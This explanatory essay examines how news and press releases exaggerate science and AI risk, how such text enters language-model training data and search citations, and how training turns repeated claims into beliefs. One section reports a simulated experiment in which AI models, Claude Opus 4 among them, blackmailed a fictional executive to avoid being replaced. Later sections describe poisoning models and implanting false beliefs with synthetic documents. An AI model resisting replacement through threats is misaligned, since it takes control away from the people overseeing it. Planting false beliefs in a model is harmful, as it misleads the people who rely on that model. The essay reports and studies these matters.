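Social, economic and environmental harms ranged from 25% of articles in Israel to 45% in South Africa. Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, ranged from 31% in the United States to 39% in Australia. These were the two most common categories in most of the countries. Overreliance on AI and the loss of human control over decisions came last, at about 9%. The percentages cover only articles that mention a harm, so they don't measure how negative AI coverage is overall. American outlets also published nearly two-thirds of those articles.

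American outlets covered a different mix of risks depending on their political leaning. Allaham and colleagues took each outlet's leaning from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources.

| Harm | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental | 37% | 26% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36% | 43% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 25% | 36% |
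| Misinformation | 22% | 21% |

The right-leaning column is based on only about 460 articles, and left- and right-leaning articles in the same category can disagree about what the risk is. Under discrimination, right-leaning outlets reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-leaning ones reported that mortgage software had turned down applicants of colour. The safety failures category had the same problem as "costs" in the newspaper study. Left-leaning outlets mostly wrote about unreliable systems with crude safeguards, while right-leaning ones mostly wrote about systems that might become powerful enough to wipe out humanity.

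*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second analysis, covered 27 countries and used different categories. Of 16,312 articles that mentioned a harm, 50.6% described a societal one, most often economic damage or political deception. Violations of law or rights, such as breaches of privacy, appeared in 32.9%. Existential risks, which include human extinction and loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.2%, and environmental harms in 1.9%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental harms less often (0.7% against 2.4%).

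This ranking is less reliable than the six-country one. GPT-4o's F1 score was only 0.60, and the researchers kept only the six of their twelve categories in which the model found at least 70% of the cases marked by people. One of the dropped categories, system failures, may be common in the news. The second study also doesn't independently confirm the first, since both draw on GDELT for the same months and probably share many articles.

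### Overstated benefits and disproportionate fear

AI news can mislead readers about risk by overstating a technology's benefits, for instance by presenting a laboratory result as a finished product. This is usually exaggeration, which researchers can detect by comparing a claim with its study. News can also give dramatic hazards more attention than they deserve compared with duller ones. This is a matter of framing and can occur even if every article is accurate. Coverage that did both might look balanced to an analyst who averaged its tone, but readers would be wrong about both the benefits and the dangers.

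Disproportionate attention is much harder to measure, because it requires an estimate of how much each hazard matters. Police reports offer at least a rough guide for fraud with cloned voices, but human extinction has no past cases to count, and estimates of its likelihood vary enormously. Existential risk is mentioned in 7% of articles on AI's harms, which will seem excessive to someone who thinks the danger is negligible and too little to someone who puts it at one in ten. None of these content analyses compares coverage with an estimate of the harm itself, so they can't establish whether the attention is disproportionate.

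The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose work Nielsen describes, argues that an "AI panic" in some of the media directs attention to possible extinction and away from present problems such as discrimination and environmental damage. Article counts from the 27-country sample fit only part of this argument. Existential risks appeared almost four times as often as environmental harms, but harms to legal rights, including discrimination, appeared more than four times as often as existential risks. Headlines or front pages might still favor existential risks over discrimination, but the analysis did not count them separately.

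The two distortions can also start from the same claim that a system is extremely capable. If a company says its software will soon outperform every doctor, a journalist can write either a hopeful story or a frightening one. Some of the most dramatic language seems to come from companies. Vicsek and colleagues found that hype usually took up only a sentence or two of an article and came from people in industry who were developing the product.

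### One story traced: the blackmail test

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a report on an experiment that soon became one of the most widely repeated stories about AI risk. The report was also the announcement, so reporters had no separate press release to compare with a paper. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies access to the email of a fictional firm and let them send messages without approval. In the best-known scenario, a model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 of 100 runs.

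Anthropic stated prominently that everything happened in controlled simulations, that all the people were fictional, and that it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The 96% figure is the frequency of blackmail in one scenario that the researchers built to provoke it, and can't be used to estimate how often a model would blackmail a customer. However, Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test, so the artificial setting doesn't necessarily make the result look worse than it should.

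News coverage left out some of these conditions. The headline of Nolan's (2025) *Fortune* article, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, kept "up to" and included the threat to the models' goals or existence. It omitted that the test was a simulation, although the photo caption referred to "fictional test scenarios". Someone who read only the headline could have thought the blackmail had happened at a real company.

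The Donut (2025), a newsletter, told readers that "most AI models on the market" would resort to similar blackmail at least 75% of the time if someone threatened to shut them down. This is an exaggeration much like those in health news, because it generalizes from the tested models to most of the market and presents the results of a particular scenario as a prediction.

Other versions kept the setting but changed something else. The Jerusalem Post described a simulated company and a fictional executive, but reported blackmail and other misconduct in as many as 96% of tested *scenarios*, when Anthropic had counted runs of a single scenario. This suggests that Claude behaved this way in nearly every situation the researchers devised. A fact-checker who only looked for "96%" in the original would have missed the error.

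The subject line of a summary sent to a mailing list at Auburn University, *new Anthropic's Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail*, didn't mention a simulation. The text said that the tests took place in controlled environments, but it gave the 96% blackmail rate in a sentence about a separate, more extreme test, in which a model could leave an executive to die by cancelling an emergency alert. By contrast, Wolf (2025) explained in the second paragraph of *When AI Agents Turn Rogue* that the companies were simulated, although the headline was alarming.

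These five versions are examples, not a random sample, so they cannot show how most outlets handled the story. They suggest that writers repeat a number more readily than the conditions attached to it. Several conditions missing from a headline still appeared in the body of the text. Sumner and colleagues found a partly similar pattern in health news, where stories often left out caveats that were in the press release.

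Even an accurate report would have left readers to decide how much the test meant. The blogger Nostalgebraist called this line of research "deeply, offensively unserious work". Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, replied in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* that Nostalgebraist had raised good points but went too far in dismissing the work. Mowshowitz argued that a model may need a prompt before it acts as an agent, but people will give models such prompts all the time. The two disagree about how much people can learn about future behaviour from an artificial scenario, and a reporter could describe the scenario accurately and still take either side.

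An alarming tone also doesn't prove that a report is exaggerated. Suppose testers told a model it was in a simulation but had accidentally connected it to the internet, and it then broke into a real company's computers. A headline saying so would be accurate, though it would sound much like the blackmail headlines of 2025. The blackmail experiment took place entirely in a simulation, so a headline that left this out could mislead even if its wording was calmer.

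## How does press-release coverage reach a language model?

Stories like those about the blackmail test are harder to trace into a model's training data than into its web searches, because the leading AI laboratories don't publish the mixtures of text they train on. Researchers examine open corpora instead. These come largely from the same public web, but the laboratories can add, remove and reweight material unseen by outsiders.

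### News and press releases in open corpora

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, an archive of regular snapshots of the public web. C4, an early example, contains 365 million English pages from the April 2019 snapshot, or about 156 billion tokens. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that Google's patent archive supplied more of this text than any other website. Wikipedia and news sites such as the *New York Times* and Al Jazeera were also in the top 25. But even the patent archive made up less than 0.05% of C4, according to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023).

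Website rankings don't show how many pages are press releases, but a rough calculation suggests that science releases make up very little of a modern corpus. FineWeb, a newer open corpus, has more than 15 trillion tokens of English text from crawls between 2013 and 2025. If it contained one copy of each of the roughly 456,000 releases on EurekAlert! by early 2021, and each copy were 1,000 tokens long, they would make up about 0.003% of it. Companies issue far more releases, and Liang and colleagues collected 537,413 of them from a period of less than three years.

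Even when press-release coverage is a tiny share of a training corpus, it can be most of what the corpus contains about one study, particularly if the paper itself is behind a paywall.

*BloombergGPT* (2023) is one of the few papers that report how much of a language model's training text came from press releases. They supplied 9 billion tokens, or 1.21% of the finance model's training text, compared with 0.70% for Bloomberg's own news and analysis. Bloomberg chose these documents for financial work, so press releases probably make up a much smaller share of a general chatbot's training text.

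The share of original research also varies between corpora. The preprint server arXiv supplies more than 12% of RedPajama, another open corpus, but many medical and engineering papers are not free to read, so a model's training data may include only their abstracts. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a language model to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A corpus of abstracts would therefore tend to contain the stronger version of a claim, even without any involvement from a press officer.

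### What filtering and deduplication remove

C4's filters reduced 1.4 trillion tokens of English text to 156 billion. They dropped lines without closing punctuation, pages of fewer than five sentences, and pages containing any word on a list of obscenities. None of these filters checks whether a claim is true or who paid for the text, and a typical press release would pass them all because it consists of complete sentences in polite English.

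Developers can also select pages by quality score or change the balance of topics and formats. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted a 200-billion-token corpus by topic and format and found that rebalancing it improved a model's performance on later tasks. News may therefore make up a different share of the training text than of the original crawl.

Deduplication removes some reprints, but how many depends on where developers look for them. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual companion. Deduplicating across all the crawls would have left 58 million, so about half were repeats. A press release that stays online for years can likewise enter a corpus several times, and reworded copies are even harder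 to remove.

### Whether blocking leaves more promotional text

News publishers increasingly disallow AI companies' crawlers, whereas press offices want as many readers as possible. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Barely Cites Syndicated News Or Press Releases* cites an analysis by the marketing software company BuzzStream, in which 79% of top news publishers blocked at least one bot that collects training text. Reputable news sites also seem to disallow AI crawlers more often than sites carrying misinformation do, according to research cited in *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026).

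No known study has measured whether publishers opting out of crawling raises the share of press releases in a corpus. The nearest parallel is state media, which ranges from editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC to government-controlled ones such as Russia's RT. Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in English FineWeb in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the rise came after mid-2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold and the number from controlled outlets changed far less. They attribute this shift to publishers opting out of crawling. They applied 2025 ratings of government control to every year, but using 2022 ratings instead also shows a large rise, from 33% to 82%.

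Controlled outlets gained a larger share of state media even as state media as a whole shrank from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period. Science coverage may be changing in a similar way, with press releases remaining while some independent reporting disappears. An AI company could offset this by paying for access to news archives, but this would not be visible in an open corpus.

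### What Google's AI Overviews cite

Searches are easier to study than training because many AI products list their sources. The largest recent audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), examines the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. More than 2 billion people now see these summaries. The researchers entered 55,393 trending US queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and obtained 7,583 summaries with 61,212 references. They rated the cited websites using an existing credibility score from 0 to 1. Reuters scores 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86 and Facebook 0.41.

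| Subject | References | Share with a rating | Average rating | Share from social and video platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 5,212 | 75% | 0.77 | 15% |
| Health | 839 | 61% | 0.74 | 11% |
| Climate | 941 | 59% | 0.72 | 9% |
| Technology | 828 | 46% | 0.63 | 20% |
| All 19 subjects | 61,212 | 60% | 0.73 | 14% |

Science had the highest average rating of any subject, while technology was well below the overall average. But the technology figure is weak because it comes from only 86 summaries, and fewer than half of their references had a rating. The unrated sites were mostly social platforms and sites owned by brands. Companies post press releases on their own sites, so the score leaves out many of the pages most relevant here. The audit also had no separate category for press releases.

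Xu and colleagues also split the summaries into 98,020 claims and used a language model to check each one against the cited pages. They found that 11.0% lacked support. In most of these cases, no cited page mentioned the claim, but 2.7% of all claims contradicted a cited page. The true rate may be lower because the checks excluded social media pages that might have supported some claims. Even on the most generous assumption about those pages, about 5% would remain unsupported.

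The support rate had little to do with the quality of the sources. A summary can misstate a good source, and if Google cites an exaggerated press release and reports it faithfully, Xu and colleagues would count the claim as supported.

An interested party's pages can influence a model's answer once a search tool has fetched them. When Li and colleagues gave a model a country's state media on a territorial dispute, its answers moved towards that country's position. The effect was strongest for English-language outlets aimed at foreign readers. Press releases also give an interested party's account, although claims about a battery are very different from territorial claims.

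### Two conflicting counts of press releases

Two marketing companies have counted how often chatbots cite press releases, and their headlines contradict each other. Muck Rack's *What is AI Reading?* (2025) reports that citations of releases increased fivefold between July and December 2025. BuzzStream found that releases "barely appear", in Search Engine Journal's words.

Much of the conflict comes from what each company counted. Muck Rack examined over a million links from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. Press releases on any website rose from 1.2% to about 6% of citations, while links to the sites of three large newswires, which distribute releases for a fee, rose from 0.2% to 1%. The report's summary presents the newswire figure as if it covered all releases, so anyone who reads only the summary will underestimate the total by a factor of six.

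BuzzStream collected 4 million citations over one week from ChatGPT and three Google products. Releases republished on sites such as Yahoo and MSN made up 0.04% of them, and newswires' own sites made up 0.21%. Company newsrooms supplied 18% of ChatGPT's citations and about 3% of those from Google's products. When asked about Target's products, ChatGPT cited a 2015 press release on the retailer's own site. Many newsroom pages are press releases, though not all, so the finding that releases barely appear applies only to copies on other sites.

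The newswire figures are the most comparable, but they still differ by a factor of five. BuzzStream's 0.21% matches Muck Rack's July figure rather than its December one. The rest of the gap could come from the choice of products, the questions or the dates. BuzzStream also identified republished material partly by comparing authors' names with publications, and acknowledged that some sites repost releases without a label.

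Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Muck Rack sells software that helps public relations teams track how their brands appear in AI answers, and a surge in citations makes that tracking seem more urgent. BuzzStream sells tools for winning coverage from journalists, which look like a better purchase if paid distribution fails. Both also asked mainly about brands and products. Muck Rack's sample questions include whether a chain of garages is worth the cost and what the return policy is for a pair of shoes. Neither company's figures show how often a chatbot cites a press release when someone asks whether a technology is dangerous.

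Citation counts also miss releases that reach the model through the news. Muck Rack classed about a quarter of all links as journalism, which would include news stories that closely follow a release.

### Releases and stories that models help to write

Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had helped to write about 24% of the text on one distribution platform, the highest share they found among corporate releases. The figure for PR Newswire, which mainly serves larger companies, was about 16%. The share reached just below 17% in science and technology releases by the end of 2023, and 14% in press releases by United Nations country teams in the third quarter of 2024. The true shares may be slightly lower, because the method wrongly attributed to AI 2–3% of corporate text from before ChatGPT existed. Growth levelled off in 2024, either because adoption had slowed or because newer models' writing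 was harder to detect.

News organisations rarely tell readers about their use of AI. Russell and colleagues checked 200 newspaper articles that their detector had flagged for AI use and found a disclosure in only seven. AI use was much more common at papers with a circulation below 100,000 (9.3% of articles) than at larger ones (1.7%), and at one chain of local papers it reached 68% of science and technology articles. Of the articles flagged as wholly AI-generated, 41% contained invented claims.

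Chat logs show more directly how reporters use chatbots. For *Developing Story*, Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024) searched a public collection of 650,000 conversations with OpenAI's models and found chats by staff of two small news organisations. They matched the chats to 111 published articles. The journalists had pasted in 182 pieces of source material, including 34 press releases and 33 news articles from other outlets. Both counts are minimums, because the researchers required a word-for-word match with a text online.

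The journalists usually published the chatbot's draft within a day, with few changes. Brigham and colleagues measured the overlap by finding the longest sequence of words that appeared in the same order in the draft and the published article, then dividing its length by the draft's length. The median was 0.62. One user asked the chatbot to rewrite another outlet's article and told it "do not make it obvious you are taking information from them". It would be hard for later readers or language models to detect that such an article was a copy. These two outlets used a free service that made its logs public, so their habits may not be typical.

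*LLMs as Science Journalists* (2026) describes models that help early-career scientists write about their work for the public before journalists cover it. In one test, a press release gets top marks if it explains related research in detail and highlights the paper's innovation. The detail would improve many releases, but a model that learned to score well might also learn to stress novelty.

### How models change a study's claims

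Whether AI makes exaggeration worse depends on how accurately models summarise research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested this on ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama. The study collected 4,300 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals, and 600 summaries of 100 full medical articles.

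The researchers checked whether summaries broadened results by dropping a quantity or a restriction on who took part, putting a past result into the present tense, or turning a finding into a recommendation. In one trial, two specific doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary left out the doses and the period and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

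The odds of containing a broad conclusion were 6.72 times as high for the models' summaries as for the full articles (95% confidence interval 4.22 to 10.71). They were 4.85 times as high as for summaries of the same articles that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch* (3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. When the models summarised abstracts, the odds were about twice those for the abstracts themselves.

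The table gives the share of texts with a broad conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts. The last column gives that share when the prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
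| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the overall odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. A simpler possibility is that the request produced longer summaries. One broad claim was enough for a summary to count as broad, so longer summaries were more likely to qualify. Claude was the exception, and none of its three versions differed significantly from the original abstracts. Reducing the randomness of the models' output to its minimum lowered the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

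These results probably overstate the harm, because many of the changes are mild. Changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" counts as broadening, though the evidence will sometimes justify it. The comparison with people also sets a high standard, since *Journal Watch* authors are specialists writing for other specialists. Press officers might have done no better than the models.

### Whether newer models are more accurate

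AI companies have replaced most of these models since the tests in early 2024 and March 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave 75 answers about research papers on microbes and cancer, with no invented or distorted claims. Smaller versions of the two models made seven and two such errors. With a sample of 75, the larger models' true error rate could still be as high as 4%. In about nine out of ten answers, both larger models also left out something that experts had included. Leaving out a condition can broaden a claim, so an answer could pass this test and still overgeneralise.

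Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate statements such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", which don't say how many patients benefit. Laypeople rated these statements as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. This may help explain why models write such sentences so readily. However, DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing established knowledge, so some of the high ratings may have been appropriate.

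The most recent test covers a different kind of overstatement, in which models exaggerate how fully earlier papers answer a new question. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) asked six leading systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude models, whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions, taken from newly accepted papers that the systems had not seen. In 43 cases, the systems said that an earlier paper answered the question completely or almost completely, and they were wrong in 34 of them. Yet when asked separately to check the paper, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims. In a comparison of 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately whether a question was new but were less likely to say so plainly in an ordinary answer.

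Zyskind measured how models describe the coverage of a paper, not how they describe the strength of its findings, so the results can't show whether the 2025 problem persists. They do show that a model can write an overstatement it would have caught in a separate check. A newer model that can read a paper correctly may therefore still write inaccurate everyday summaries. No known study has repeated the 2025 comparison on the models people use now.

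### From model output back into training text

Machine-written text was entering training corpora before ChatGPT. C4 includes patents that software had translated into English, and Dodge and colleagues predicted in 2021 that the share of machine-written text would grow. A press officer can now use one model to draft a release, and a reporter can use another to turn it into a story. A crawler may then collect the release and the story as training data for a third model.

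Search completes the same loop faster, because a chatbot can cite a page soon after another model writes it. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detector flagged about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated, with the highest share for environmental questions. Russell and colleagues used the same detector, so any systematic error in it would affect both results.

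Nobody has followed a claim around this loop to see whether it gets broader with each pass. The 2025 summaries give some reason to expect that it would, because their errors ran mostly in one direction. ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 of the 100 medical abstracts and narrowed those of only three. If the errors had been evenly balanced, later rewrites might have cancelled some of them out. The broadening has a limit, since a model can drop the words "in mice" only once, and a writer who returns to the original paper can restore them.

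AI companies could try to break the loop by removing machine-written pages from their corpora. But detectors identify those pages by their writing style, so they would miss a chatbot's exaggerated claim once a reporter had put it into their own words.

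## How does training turn repeated coverage into a belief?

Suppose a corpus contains 40 texts about an invented study that found only a correlation between living near a data centre and sleeping worse. Two of the texts, the paper and a database entry for it, state that living near a data centre "is associated with" poor sleep. The other 38, a press release and the news stories that followed it, state that it "causes" poor sleep.

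### Why prediction rewards matching the text

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that only these two phrases can follow the words "living near a data centre". If the model gives "causes" a probability of q, the pretraining penalty described earlier is −ln q in 38 of the texts and −ln(1 − q) in the other two. The average penalty is therefore

L(q) = −0.95 ln q − 0.05 ln(1 − q)

This loss is lowest at q = 0.95, where its slope, −0.95/q + 0.05/(1 − q), is zero. The best prediction therefore equals the share of texts that use the word.

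| Probability given to "causes" | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.85 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.20 |
| 99.9% | 0.35 |

A model that matched the paper and gave "causes" a probability of only 5% would incur about 14 times the minimum penalty, although its prediction would be closer to the evidence. Near-certainty in "causes" also incurs a larger penalty than 95%, because the penalty on the two research texts becomes very large. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the corpus, whether or not the majority is right.

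### The ideal predictor as a mixture of sources

The words before a phrase usually give some clue to who wrote it, and a good predictor uses that clue. The ideal prediction is

P(x|c) = Σ P(s|c) P(x|s,c)

Here c is the context (the text so far), x is a possible continuation, and s is a type of source, such as a research paper or a news story. P(s|c) is the probability that the context comes from a source of type s, and P(x|s,c) is the probability that such a source would continue the context with x. Σ adds up the products over all types of source.

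*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a more general version of the formula, with a hidden "concept" behind each document instead of a source type. The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for any perfect predictor of the corpus, even one that never computes the separate terms.

In the example, research texts always continue with "is associated with" and news texts always continue with "causes". A context that is equally common in both leaves the probability of a research text at 2 in 40, so the predicted probability of "causes" is 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1, or 95%. Suppose instead that the context includes the headings "Abstract" and "Participants", and is 100 times as common in research texts as in news. The odds of a research text rise from 2:38 to 200:38, which is a probability of 84%, and the predicted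 probability of "causes" falls to 16%.

| Context | Probability of a research text | "causes" | "is associated with" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 100 times as common in research texts | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Found only in research texts | 100% | 0% | 100% |

An ideal predictor thus keeps the paper's careful wording but uses it mainly when the context looks like a paper. Its answer depends on how someone asks, so it has no single belief about data centres in the sense used here. But people who ask a chatbot about their sleep rarely write like journal authors, so they would mostly get the news version.

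There is some evidence that real models infer the type of source. Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial documents, each generated from a hidden concept, and the models could infer the concept from a few examples in a prompt. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models learn to recognise truthful and untruthful kinds of author. Before a model wrote an answer, the researchers could tell from its internal activity whether the answer would be truthful. Further training on one set of facts also made the model more truthful on other topics.

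If Joshi and colleagues are right, post-training for accuracy might make a chatbot answer more like a careful source, even about studies that post-training never covers. In the formula, this would raise P(s|c) for careful sources. But the model would still need to have learned what a careful source wrote about the study. If the paper is paywalled and the corpus contains only news coverage of it, the model would have to guess the paper's wording from similar papers.

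### Where real models depart from the ideal

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model would need a prohibitive amount of training data to match the distribution of text exactly. Models are most likely to get rare facts wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, the researchers expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model might therefore repeat a heavily covered claim correctly but invent the findings of a study that received one short report.

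Repetition strengthens recall, but unevenly. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) added facts to the training of OLMo, an open model, and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each encounter raised a fact's probability, but part of the gain was lost before the next one. The gain was largest for the original wording, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for questions that required combining facts.

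*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that recall rises roughly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency, and that this relationship appears early in training. Going from ten texts to a hundred therefore helps about as much as going from one to ten. *LMEnt* (2025) adds that frequency alone doesn't determine what a model learns and forgets. When a fact appears in training may also matter, as may the names texts use for the people and things involved.

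Choosing an answer from a model's probabilities can exaggerate a majority in the training texts. A chatbot that always picks the most probable continuation would say "causes" every time, even if only 60% of the texts did. Post-training may reinforce this. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which rewards confident guessing.

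Training may favour true statements over errors when the true statements fit together and the errors don't. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using small models trained on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, so a model that only copied the proportions would assign the right answer a probability of 50%. When the wrong answers were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned the right answer 59%. When the wrong answers all followed the same false rule, the figure was 49%, and models of up to 3 billion parameters also stayed close to 50%.

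With one unexplained exception, the models in Krestnikov's experiments did not filter out a consistent false rule. When the rule supplied 80% of the training answers, they preferred the false answer in 90% of comparisons. Mathematics problems are very different from news, but the distinction between scattered and consistent errors seems relevant. Reporters who each misread a paper in their own way would produce scattered errors, but when they all follow one exaggerated press release, they repeat the same error, which is the kind the models usually failed to filter out.

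### What happened when researchers trained models on false claims

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) studied continued pretraining, in which a developer updates an existing model by training it on new documents. The experiments used four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and 52 well-established facts. Each fact had a plausible false alternative, such as hockey players hitting a "ball" instead of a "puck". Each training text stated either the true or the false version in the style of news, encyclopedias, academic writing, forums or social media. The poison ratio is the share of these texts that stated the false version.

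The models gave the false answer in 5–9% of cases at a poison ratio of 0.1, 27–33% at 0.5, and more than 55% at 0.9 and above. Between a quarter and a third of answers were usually ambiguous, whatever the ratio, so raising it mostly replaced correct answers with false ones rather than making the models less certain.

These results roughly match the mixture formula. At a ratio of 0.1, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 8% false, 64% correct and 28% ambiguous answers. Of the unambiguous answers, 11% were false, close to the 10% of texts that were false. At a ratio of 0.5, about 30% false and 30% ambiguous answers would mean that around 43% of the unambiguous answers were false. That share may be below half because the models had already learned the right answers.

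A model's preferred answer to a question typically stayed the same for a long stretch of training and then flipped within a short one. With only false texts, a visible shift came after about 1,000 of roughly 12,000 training steps. A developer who tested a model shortly before a flip would find nothing wrong.

The models' beliefs changed most on concrete, commonly known facts and less on specialised or time-specific ones. This is surprising, since the models had presumably seen the common facts far more often in their original training. Churina and colleagues do not establish the reason, but it may be that swapping "puck" for "ball" conflicts with little else a model has learned.

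The training was much harsher than a normal update. The new corpus contained only statements of these facts, and the models' scores on a common-sense test also fell sharply. After about 300 steps, a model could still fluently justify a false answer, for example that helium has atomic number 4 "because it has 4 protons". After more than 1,000 steps, the explanations often broke down into repetition while the false answer remained. Churina and colleagues also define a belief as a preference between two answers, which is a weaker standard than consistent use across different tasks.

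### How deep implanted beliefs go

Slocum and colleagues applied the stricter standard, using the tests of practical use and debate described earlier. They implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, another language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, describing a world in which the claim was true. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the combined text.

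Most of the claims counted as beliefs by these tests. The model still asserted them when a prompt warned it that it had learned something false and told it to answer from first principles. Giving a second model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. The probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe could still separate most implanted claims from real knowledge, but not the most plausible ones.

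The claims that resisted training were those that plainly contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. The probability the model gave a claim before training predicted fairly well how successfully it could be implanted, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most measures. This seems to conflict with *Layer of Truth*, which found that beliefs about common facts changed most. But a false law of gravity creates contradictions throughout physics, far more than the wrong name for a piece of hockey equipment would, and the tests in *Believe It or Not* were designed to expose them.

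Exaggerated science news usually resembles the plausible claims more than the absurd ones. Replacing "is associated with" with "causes" is a small change, and it contradicts nothing a model has learned about data centres or sleep. A model's resistance to a false law of gravity would therefore offer little protection against this kind of exaggeration.

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents and found that belief typically emerged with 2,000 to 10,000 of them. The model was more likely to believe the claim when the documents agreed with one another and stated it directly, but replacing invented experts and institutions with well-known ones made no difference. A model trained only on paraphrases of one text could repeat the claim but used it less in other tasks than a model trained on varied documents. By analogy, ten differently written stories might do more to establish a claim than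 ten reprints, though nobody has tested this with real news.

Adding a warning to the top of every document weakened the model's belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. This was true both of a warning that described the text as "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data" to make models believe something false, and of a longer one that also listed which parts were false. The model could recognise the warning when asked whether such a document was trustworthy, but it still learned the claim from the document.

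The model applied the claim even in contexts without a warning. An ideal predictor would have treated documents with warnings as a separate type of source and used their claims only in contexts with a warning. A caveat at the top of an exaggerated story may fail in the same way, although a caveat in the news normally limits a claim rather than calling the whole text false.

Only one approach completely prevented the model from believing the false claims. Slocum and colleagues turned the documents into conversations in which they told the model that the claims were false and that it had to pretend they were true. After training on these conversations, the model answered correctly when tested without the instruction. They suggest that the instruction, which news stories lack, led the model to learn the claims as part of a role.

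### Where and when a model acquires a belief

In the 3-billion-parameter model tested in *Layer of Truth*, the preference for false answers appeared mainly in the last third of its layers. Copying internal activity from an unpoisoned model into one layer at a time restored the preference for correct answers in up to 57% of cases. This indicates where the model selects an answer, but the underlying information could be stored elsewhere.

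An experiment from October 2026 gives better evidence about timing. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used two checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) of the same model, one from before post-training and one from after. They trained the earlier checkpoint on documents containing a false claim, recorded how each parameter changed, and added those changes to the later checkpoint, a method they call grafting.

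Grafting transferred the belief to a model that had not been trained on the documents after its post-training. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in five false claims averaged 10 in the unmodified model, 82 with grafting, and 93 when Nutter and colleagues trained the later checkpoint directly. They infer that what a model learns from such documents is largely independent of what post-training changes.

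They also ran the stages in their normal order, training the model on the false documents and then on 200,000 post-training examples. The resulting model gave things invented in the documents a 94–95% chance of being real, compared with 53% for a model that had not seen them. A belief can therefore survive post-training that doesn't address it. However, in another experiment, post-training undid much of the effect of documents about how an AI should behave, and commercial post-training is far more extensive.

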